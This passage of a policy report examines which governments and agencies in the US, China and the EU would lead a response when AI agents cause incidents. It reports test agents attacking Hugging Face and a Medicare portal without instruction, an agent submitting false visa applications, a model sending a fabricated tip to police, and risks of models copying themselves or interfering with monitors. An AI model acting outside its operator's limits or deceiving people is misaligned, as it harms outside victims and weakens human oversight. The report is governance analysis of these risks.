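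The Force responded by warning AI companies that it would not tolerate late notification or a failure to put things right. Clayton said on 17 October that he and his colleagues had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk (2026). He also said that the Force was considering mandatory reporting. For a few days, the Force acted rather like a lead body, dealing with the developer on the government's behalf and telling it what to do. However, it had no new legal power, and Anthropic was easy to instruct because it had already come forward. The Force's first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

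By November the Force was relying more on incentives. Officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months to encourage AI developers to report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. Companies would probably report more if they expected less punishment, but federal agencies cannot stop a state's lawsuit, and California sued OpenAI within a week of that meeting.

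The Force also wants banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks. A 2015 law protects firms that share information about digital threats with each other and the government, but CNA reported that the law would expire in December. If Congress lets it lapse, firms may share less information despite the Force's request.

### How the key practices define an incident

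The visa applications show why a cyber definition is too narrow for AI. A State Department cyber team could have correctly concluded that nothing was wrong with its systems. On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives a better-fitting definition and sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the Commerce Department and houses the testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

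"SI control incident" is the agencies' official term for a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator has set. Those limits may define the scope of the agent's task or keep it under human oversight, and they may be implicit. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

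Under this definition the AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. An event can be both, as in July, or a control incident alone, for instance when an agent makes a payment, moves a machine or contacts people outside the company without authorisation. The visa applications clearly fit the definition.

The definition excludes cases in which an attacker gives the agent its instructions. For example, an agent might read a web page, follow a command that somebody hid there, and break into a hospital. The agencies would treat that as an instructed action, so it would not by itself be a control incident. The distinction helps in finding out what went wrong, because a hijacked agent needs a different repair from one that acted against its instructions. But it would be a poor trigger for a response, because in the first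 hours the hospital can't tell which kind of agent it is dealing with, and it needs the same help either way.

The practices follow five stages:

| Stage | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Restrict what agents can reach, build ways to stop them quickly, rehearse, and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity and keep agents from interfering with the monitors |
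| Respond | Preserve evidence, shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords or keys they obtained |
| Recover | Check that the agents are securely contained before restarting them |
| Report | Inform the people affected, notify the government and share information with the public |

The channel for outsiders is a small item, but it could have mattered in July by giving Hugging Face somewhere to send its evidence. The practice on restarting is also sound. Before switching the agents back on, a company should verify that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. But the company's own senior leaders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the agents had been attacking other companies, those companies would have good reason to want a say in that decision.

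The agencies ask each company to score the severity of its incidents, but they list severity scores among their own future work. Until they produce a common scale, one developer could rate an incident "low" that another would rate "high", and the government could not tie a level of response to either rating. The existing federal scale for cyberattacks would not serve as that common scale, since it measures only likely harm.

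### Whom a company should notify

Under Practice 9, "Notify Government", a company should first meet its legal duties, including any duty to report a cyber incident to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about the control incident or near-miss. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

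If the practices had existed in July, OpenAI might have reported one attack to four agencies. CISA and the FBI would have learned what had happened to Hugging Face, while CAISSI and the NSA would have learned why the AI agents did it. Responders need both accounts together, because CISA can't advise other possible victims well without knowing what the agents were looking for, and CAISSI can't judge how serious the behaviour was without knowing what damage it did. Practice 9 doesn't make any agency the single point of contact for reports, though the agencies can pass reports to one another.

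For now, the law requires little early in an incident. The federal 72-hour reporting rule for critical businesses was still unfinished in mid-November. California gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, as Jefferson Public Radio noted, so a company could report slowly and still comply. Anything more depends on voluntary cooperation. Michael's reporting process could replace the four federal addresses with one, but if his staff design it without the other agencies, it could just as easily add a fifth.

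CAISSI is also poorly equipped to receive urgent reports. In November it had no permanent leader and an annual allocation of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Such closeness might speed up a response, but it might also make a developer in a political dispute with the administration hesitate to report a serious mistake.

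### The organisations that agents harm

In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected that the practices leave out the victims. The co-founder counted roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimated the true number at over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The practices are written mainly for organisations that are training or testing agents, but none of the victims, which included Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the State Department, was doing so at the time.

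The criticism is largely right, although Mitiga stands to benefit if companies spend more on defending themselves. Under the practices, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised and share timelines and transcripts with their technical staff. But this leaves victims waiting to hear from the developer, which can take a long time. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. A police force in that position needs advice on how to recognise an agent's work in its own records, which the co-founder recommends organisations prepare to do.

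The same gap appears in the practices' use of "recover", which means safely restarting the agents, not rebuilding after a disaster. If an agent wiped a hospital's records, the guidance for that stage would include nothing about getting them back. Much of CISA's general advice for victims of cyberattacks would apply, but a victim would have to work out which parts change when the intruder is a product that its company no longer controls.

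### Unclear roles among companies and prosecutors

NIST had heard about similar confusion before the attack. On 14 May it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and in November it published their views as Internal Report 8621. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's summary of the report, lists several areas for future work, including clarifying who is responsible for what among model developers, the businesses that deploy the models and their users.

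Participants wanted clear responsibilities across all suppliers. A hospital might buy a scheduling agent from a software firm, which rents a model from a developer, which runs it on a cloud provider's servers. If the agent starts cancelling operations, the hospital can disconnect its own computers, but the agent may still have access to other connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants warned of this problem and discussed stronger contract terms on who must notify whom. Such terms would help the hospital get a quick answer from its supplier, but they would not help an organisation like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI for the test that went wrong.

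The report records workshop opinions rather than tests of what works, and it covers roles among companies more than roles among agencies. As a result of the report, NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That would extend official guidance to AI incidents that involve no break-in. But NIST writes guidance and does not command responders, so a better guide would still not settle who leads.

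The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force through a memorandum of 13 October, which it announced on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, keeps offices' work from conflicting and recommends which cases to pursue first. It also writes guidance for prosecutors, advises on new laws and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. Two senior department officials lead the task force, and the FBI has a representative on it.

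This gives the Force a single point of contact at the Justice Department, which should save time in an incident. But the memorandum is mainly about misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters. In a case like July's, the task force could decide which prosecutors examine OpenAI's conduct, but it would have no role in shutting down the agents or restoring Hugging Face's service.

### Who would lead today

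If OpenAI's agents attacked a company like Hugging Face again in December 2026, no single body would lead. The FBI and CISA would divide the work under PPD-41, if it is still in force. They might leave most of the work to the two companies if the attack were too small to count as significant under that directive. Clayton would probably speak for the government and pressure the developer, as he did over the visa applications.

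Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, gives a reason to be content with the cyber agencies. He argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. If so, CISA already knows much of what developers need to hear. This is a good argument about prevention. It is weaker as an argument about response, because several jobs in July had no counterpart in an ordinary hack:

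| Job | Who would do it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Helping the victim | CISA |
| Tracing the attack to a developer | The FBI, unless the developer recognises its own agents first |
| Switching the agents off | The developer, with no agency clearly assigned to order it |
| Finding out why the agents acted | Unassigned; CAISSI has the expertise but depends on voluntary reports |
| Deciding when the agents may run again | The developer's senior leaders |
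| Leading if no computer system was compromised | Unassigned |
| Writing and rehearsing a contingency plan | Possibly Clayton, if his planning task covers control incidents |

The Force has also created a second route to the White House. Disputes under PPD-41 go up through the National Security Council's committees, whereas Clayton's Force reports to the president and Wiles. Two agencies that disagreed about shutting down a developer's servers could each take the case up by a different route. An incident that crossed borders would add another channel, since the administration has announced a separate one with China for AI incidents.

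The president could settle most of this without Congress. He could put one agency in charge of control incidents, make CAISSI responsible for explaining them and tell Michael to create a single place to report them. PPD-41, a presidential directive, assigned its leads in the same way. A standing power to make an unwilling developer shut down its agents would probably need a new law. The Force was asked to examine how the government could respond with its existing powers.

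## AI in China's national emergency plan

Grundy and Sadler urged Australia to write an AI crisis plan and used China, whose national emergency plan mentions AI, as their model. The plan mentions AI only once, in a list of things officials should monitor, and names no lead body for AI-caused incidents. The most detailed Chinese guidance on responding to such incidents comes from a standards committee and is not binding. But China's general rules for emergencies are strict, and a few of them would suit an AI incident better than their Australian, British or American counterparts.

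### One phrase in a monitoring list

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued the *National Emergency Response Plan* (2025) in February 2025. It replaced a 2005 plan. An April 2025 newsletter from Peking University's urban governance institute remarked on the high standing of a joint Party and government document.

The phrase 人工智能安全 appears in the plan's subsection on monitoring. It can mean "AI safety" or "AI security" because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". Local governments and ministries must carry out "comprehensive monitoring" of a long list that includes the weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases, plant pests, food safety, unusual financial movements, data security and, at the end, AI. They should share what they find, look for early signs of an emergency and suggest warnings.

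AI's place in the plan's list of emergencies shows that China's leaders think AI could cause emergencies, but not how severe they expect those to be. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* says that listing AI beside earthquakes and epidemics indicates that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The list also includes plant pests, so AI's inclusion is weak support for that conclusion.

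AI is missing from the two parts of the plan that matter more for deciding who leads. One sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security" incidents such as terrorism and unrest. Cyber, data and information security incidents count as accidents, alongside factory explosions and nuclear leaks. The other part names the coordinating bodies:

| Kind of emergency | Who coordinates nationally |
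|---|---|
| Natural disasters and workplace accidents | Ministry of Emergency Management |
| Cyber, data and information security incidents | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |
| Public health emergencies | National Health Commission |
| Sudden environmental damage | Ministry of Ecology and Environment |
| Major social security incidents | Ministry of Public Security |

An AI-caused incident would go to whichever of these bodies had the most relevant remit. The emergency ministry would coordinate the response if AI control software caused an explosion at a chemical plant, and the CAC would if an agent broke into a ministry's network. The CAC is the most likely lead for most control incidents. It has one advantage over the American and British cyber agencies because it also regulates generative AI services and so already deals with the developers. Its position would be weaker if an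 agent did harm without compromising any system or data, because it would then have to rely on its role as regulator rather than on the plan.

Xinhua, the state news agency, published only what it called the plan's main contents, so an unpublished passage could in principle assign a lead for AI incidents.

### Who plans and who commands

According to Shenzhen officials' explanation of their own planning rules, China built its present system of emergency plans after the 2003 SARS epidemic. The system, usually called "one plan, three systems", consists of contingency plans at every level of government and the institutions, procedures and laws that support them. The main law, the Emergency Response Law, divides emergency work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The national plan mentions AI only under monitoring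 and early warning.

The national plan sets general principles. Separate plans for particular hazards give details such as the triggers for each level of response. Each ministry writes the plans for its own field, and the emergency ministry makes sure they fit together. Gansu province's rules of July 2025 divide the work in the same way among provincial departments. The bodies in charge of a plan must rehearse it regularly, and officials who fail to write, revise or rehearse their plans can face sanctions.

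This planning duty looks stricter than the British one, but it has the same gap. No ministry is publicly responsible for AI-caused incidents, so none has to plan for them. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents defines such incidents, sets four levels of severity and puts a named leadership group within the ministry in charge. No equivalent plan for AI appears to have been published.

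The level of government in charge depends on the severity of the emergency. A county normally directs the response to an ordinary emergency and a city to a larger one, while the province takes charge of the two most serious grades. If an emergency crosses boundaries, the affected areas respond jointly or the level of government above them takes over. The central leadership can also set up a national command body. All responders and equipment at the scene come under one command, which could settle a dispute over when to disconnect a hospital's data centre. By contrast, the lead bodies in Britain and the United States mostly coordinate.

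An AI-caused incident may not have a single scene the way a flood does. Suppose an agent runs on servers in Guizhou, its developer is in Hangzhou, and the hospitals it has disrupted are in Guangdong. Three provinces would be involved, so under the boundary rule the case would probably go to the central government. That seems sensible, but the provinces would first have to realise that they were all dealing with the same agent.

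Two other rules would help with incidents that look minor at first. Officials must immediately report any event that could develop into a major emergency, whatever its current grade. They must also decisively raise the level of response to extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous. Under these rules, Services Australia's low rating of the Medicare breach would not by itself have justified failing to report it, but officials would still have had to recognise that the breach might be a sign of something worse.

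The organisation involved in an emergency must also act at once to control the situation and report truthfully to the local Party committee and government. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital would presumably have to do this, whereas OpenAI had no duty to tell Australia anything. But the duty applies only in an emergency, which the plan defines as a sudden event that causes or could cause serious harm to society and requires an emergency response. A company could argue that a quiet intrusion did not meet this definition.

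### The TC260 guide for AI companies

The most specific Chinese guidance on AI incidents comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 consulted on a draft for two weeks in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide*. It released the final guide on 22 September 2025, as MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reported. The China Law & Practice database, however, gives the guide's formal date as 15 September. The guide is for companies that provide generative AI services and divides incidents into ten categories.

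The newsletter AI Safety in China, published by the research group Concordia AI, describes three broad types of incident: harmful content (including a model explaining how to hack a computer), data leaks or tampering, and cyberattacks (such as altering the model itself). In most of these, an outsider attacks the AI service or the service produces something it should not. An agent that breaks into someone else's system without being instructed to does not fit easily into any of the three types.

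TC260 grades severity by three criteria: the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses, and the harm to society. Level 1 is the most serious, the reverse of the American scale. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be Level 1, or "especially major". A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2, "major". Level 3 is "significant" and Level 4 is "general".

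Like the American scale, this one measures harm and would probably give its lowest rating to a harmless escape from a test.

The guide's four phases follow those of the Emergency Response Law, except that the last one is about learning from the incident:

| Phase | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Set up a response team and escalation procedures, train staff, hold drills and keep test questions up to date |
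| Monitoring and early warning | Watch the model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic in real time, with automatic alerts |
| Response | Classify the incident, activate the plan, contain the problem by suspending the service or retraining the model, and report to regulators |
| Review and improvement | Audit what happened, share the lessons and update plans and training |

Concordia AI describes these duties by phase, not by level, and gives no reporting deadline for any level. Companies have to notify regulators of "significant" incidents, which may mean Level 3 and above, because Concordia AI uses the same word for Level 3. It does not specify which regulator. For most AI companies the natural one would be the CAC, but under the national plan a company that had caused a wider emergency would also have to tell the local government.

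The guide itself is not binding. TC260's secretariat issues it in a series of technical documents that offer guidance on applying standards, according to a January 2026 draft in the same series. Companies' binding obligations come from other rules, including existing requirements to assess models before release and to report incidents. The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that commits the state to better risk monitoring, but Concordia AI found no new binding duties for developers in it.

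A voluntary guide can influence companies if regulators refer to it when they approve products, and Chinese guidance sometimes becomes a mandatory standard. In August 2026, China's industry ministry was one of the contributors to a draft international guideline on managing incidents in generative AI services. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, lists the draft among its meeting documents.

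### Adding developers' safety policies

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes a different kind of trigger. In a frontier safety policy, a developer commits to take particular measures if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 12 companies had one by December 2025.

Under the proposal, a Chinese developer would set thresholds for how much its model could help somebody make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and for how well it could escape its creators' control. The developer would then test the model at fixed intervals. An existing framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI shows how this could work. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer needs stronger protections and more oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a "red line",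 for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, the developer may have to restrict further development or release.

The paper suggests measures for each of the law's four phases. Before an emergency, developers would tie security measures to the thresholds, warn one another of new dangers and set up a direct line to the authorities. Cloud providers would help the authorities watch for models copying themselves. During an emergency, developers would suspend access to the dangerous model, including for their own staff, and cloud providers could cut off the hardware it needed to spread. Afterwards, developers would investigate without looking for someone to punish, and would rehearse similar incidents with cloud providers and officials.

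Regulators could enforce much of this through registration. Companies must already register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and must pass a security assessment first. A standard from April 2025 requires paperwork on training data and monitoring, as well as tests for 31 risks. Regulators would add catastrophic risks to the tests, and the paperwork would have to include a safety policy with several thresholds above the model's current abilities. TC260 raised such risks in its February 2024 draft of the requirements, where it told providers to pay attention to models that might replicate themselves, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

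A trigger based on capability would fill a gap in both the Chinese and the American severity scales, because a model could set it off before doing any harm. But it would activate the company's measures, not the government's, and no threshold in the proposal would transfer the lead to a ministry. The paper acknowledges this emphasis and compares its aim to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

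Registration would also come too late for some control incidents. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a Chinese company at that stage might not yet have applied to register its model. Suspending access would do little about models whose weights are already public, and Chinese developers increasingly release weights, as Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* notes.

Companies also might not comply. Three Chinese companies promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. None had done so when the paper appeared, although several Western signatories hadn't either. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from their risk tests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the April 2025 standard, doubted that regulators could enforce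 the standard's stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

### Exercises, activations and loss of control

The Chinese government does not appear to have publicly activated or rehearsed its national emergency plan for an AI-caused incident, though it may have held unannounced exercises. The closest known event is a set of national trials, reported by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, in which 251 teams used AI to find software flaws, detect attacks and spot suspicious AI agents. The trials tested technical skills that responders would need, but not who would take command.

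In its best-known work on AI, the emergency ministry likewise uses it as a tool. Jiang (2025), in *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model*, quotes an official calling the ministry's model, Jiu'an, the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters. If a fault in a widely used AI model also affected Jiu'an, the headquarters could lose one of its tools during the response.

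The authorities have dealt with one real scare, in early 2026, when the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that the agent might carry out unauthorised operations. In March, CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team, warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or essential production data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor their agents and shut down any that behaved abnormally. Several bodies acted quickly on early warnings, and early warning is the phase where the national plan mentions AI. But the case is little guide to how they would handle the next phase, because telling state offices not to use an agent is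 much easier than stopping one that is already doing damage.

It is also unclear how far the plan covers loss of control. "AI safety" is broad enough to include it, but the published text does not define the term, and according to Concordia AI, the TC260 guide does not mention loss of control. Officials have paid more attention to this danger since then. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in TC260's risk framework of September 2025. The committee released a new version a year later under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development may outpace people's ability to foresee and control it.

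President Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, apparently for the first time, but DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that it is unclear whether he used the term as AI safety researchers do. The term is similarly unclear in a policy on AI agents that the CAC and two other bodies issued in May 2026. Outlook India reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. If developers can still block the agent and recover, this is closer to an ordinary control incident than to a system that nobody can stop. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which could make some of the policy's requirements binding on companies.

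A report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), proposed international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models once somebody identifies a catastrophic risk, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. But no published Chinese plan assigns those decisions to anyone. If a developer in Hangzhou reported that its model had copied itself onto rented servers in several provinces, the CAC would probably receive the report, and perhaps also handle messages on the new channel with Washington for AI incidents. Its staff would have to work out during the incident who could order the cloud companies to switch the servers off.

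## The European Union and incidents that cross borders

The European Union probably has clearer rules than Australia, Britain, the United States or China on whom an AI company must tell after a serious incident. Under the AI Act, its main law on AI, companies report to the regulators that supervise AI products and models. Other bodies handle crises, and the Act does not require the regulators to alert them. If an incident crosses the Union's borders, governments have even fewer rules to rely on, because no treaty specifically obliges a country to warn others about an AI system.

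### Two routes for incident reports

The Act treats AI products separately from the general-purpose models that many of them run on. A high-risk system is an AI product with a sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants or helping to run a power grid. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Sharing of information on serious incidents*, if a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider (the company that put it on the market) must report it to a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces product rules. The provider reports in the country where the incident happened, and the authority must inform the European Commission immediately.

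The other route is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. Their providers report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act requires them to do this "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadlines. Those are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act.

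| What happened | High-risk system (AI Act, Article 73) | Systemic-risk model (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying itself out | No separate deadline | 5 days |
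| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and companies may send an incomplete report first. Signatories of the Code also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused, so only the Act's vaguer wording binds it.

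The five-day deadline is the most useful one for control incidents. If it had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August instead of waiting until 10 September. The Code's deadlines start when the company learns its model was involved. Signatories also agree to look for incidents, for example by following news reports and giving outsiders a way to report them. Australia's planned reporting rule does not yet include a duty to look for incidents.

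The word "irreversible" weakens the two-day deadline. If an AI agent stopped card payments in three countries for a day and the banks then restored them, its developer could argue that the disruption was reversible, and that it therefore had 15 days to report or no duty to report at all.

### Which duties apply in late 2026

In July 2026 the Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

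The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems is in a different chapter of the Act, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. If hospital triage software sent urgent cases to the back of the queue in December 2026, its provider would probably not have to report under the AI Act, though it might under the rules for medical devices. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main new duty that began in August concerns transparency, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

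The duties for systemic-risk models have applied since August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. For now, the reporting duty for these models is the only AI-specific one in the Union that would help much in a large-scale incident.

The duty to report incidents may not cover models that a company is still testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while signatories to the Code are expected to manage a model's risks throughout its life. A company could therefore dispute whether it had to report an incident with an experimental agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. This is a serious gap because the best-known control incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing.

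National authorities are also behind schedule. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, give the delay in setting up national governance as one reason for changing the Act.

### What the regulators can order

A market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous product. The AI Office can demand documents from a model's provider and test the model. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the Union, or withdraw it from the market.

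Osborne Clarke's annotated copy of the amended law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever they are based. The Commission can therefore use these powers on foreign companies, which gives it more influence over a Californian developer than Australia had.

The EU AI Act's powers are for regulating a market. They let regulators inform, investigate and restrict, but not direct an emergency response. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, lists the Union among the jurisdictions that require incident reports, but adds that "reporting is not response". If an agent running on its developer's servers in Oregon was disrupting the port of Rotterdam, withdrawing the model from sale in Europe would not stop the agent. The AI Office cannot tell a hospital to switch to paper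 or the police to seize a server, and the Act does not put it in charge of the agencies that can.

### The Union's crisis mechanisms

Each member state remains responsible for emergencies on its own territory, and the Union's institutions coordinate and support. They have three main ways of doing so:

| Mechanism | Who activates it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) | The country holding the presidency of the Council, where the member states' ministers meet | Joint political decisions and a shared account of the facts |
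| Civil Protection Mechanism | Any affected country, by asking for help | Rescue teams, equipment and supplies from other countries |
| Cyber crisis blueprint of June 2025 | National cyber agencies, which escalate an incident through their networks | An agreed division of work in a cyber crisis |

The IPCR is the closest thing the Union has to Britain's COBR. The presidency can first activate it only to share information and move to full activation later, as Croatia did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Activation is automatic if a member state invokes the solidarity clause, a treaty article under which the others must help it after a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. The presidency rotates every six months, so if an AI-caused incident began on 30 December 2026, Ireland would chair the response for two days before Lithuania took over.

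The Civil Protection Mechanism deals only with damage, so countries can get help before anyone knows the cause. If a faulty model caused a blackout in part of Portugal, other countries could send generators while investigators were still looking for the fault, and Portugal would stay in charge of the response. The Commission runs the mechanism's coordination centre in Brussels around the clock, and countries outside the Union can also ask for help.

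A control incident would most likely enter the EU's crisis arrangements through the cyber blueprint. National technical teams exchange information first. If the incident is large enough, it goes to EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises, and then to the Council's political level. The Union's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines a large-scale cybersecurity incident as one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two member states. As in Australia and the United States, an incident can qualify without an attacker. The blueprint is only a recommendation, but NIS2 requires every member state to designate a cyber crisis authority and adopt a response plan. The AI Act contains no comparable planning duty.

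The AI Office does not appear to have its own seat in any of these mechanisms. The Commission, which the Office is part of, takes part in all of them and could bring in the Office's staff. But someone would have to think of doing so, and in Australia nobody thought of the AI Safety Institute for more than a week.

Incident reports also go to separate authorities. Suppose an AI agent breaks into hospitals in Belgium and France. Under the cybersecurity directive, the hospitals would send an early warning to their national cyber authorities within 24 hours, while the developer would have up to five days to tell the AI Office. The cyber agencies would know which systems had stopped working, but the AI Office might be the only public body that knew the cause. The Commission runs both the AI Office and the coordination centre in Brussels, so it could partly fix this by instructing the office to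 pass urgent reports to the centre on the day they arrive. Sharing the reports with the national cyber agencies as well would probably require an agreement on how those agencies protect the companies' confidential information.

EU arrangements would be harder to apply to an incident that compromised no computer. If an AI agent submitted thousands of false applications through public websites in several countries, this might not count as a cyber incident, and the countries would have no disaster to request help for. A government could still raise the matter through the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), but only if it thought the matter serious enough.

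### The American-Chinese channel

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and on 25 September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had discussed the idea since 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration took up the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both governments.

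Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, said the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents (The Business Times, *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). The mechanism is separate from a new dialogue between the two governments on AI's risks and benefits.

The United States and China use different names for both arrangements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council used "AI" for both, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the American term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording,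 according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in names probably matters much less than the lack of a definition of an incident.

Nobody has publicly said who will staff either end of the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that official statements explained neither this nor what would happen after an alert. Bessent's role in the talks could mean that the Treasury will staff the US end, but the Treasury does not investigate intrusions or test models for dangerous behaviour. If a warning from Beijing arrived there at night, staff would have to know which other agency to contact.

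There has been little visible progress since September. Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither report on the meeting mentions the incident channel, and there seems to have been no public announcement that it is working.

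Specialists disagree about when a government should use the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. Triolo's trigger would produce more false alarms, but it would cover a quiet intrusion like the Medicare breach while there was still time to prevent worse harm. If governments waited for the kind of incident Chan describes, the victim would often know about the damage before the warning arrived.

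Triolo also points out that both governments would first need their own rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The gap is large in the United States, where companies still mostly report to the federal government voluntarily. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

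### The duty to warn after a nuclear accident

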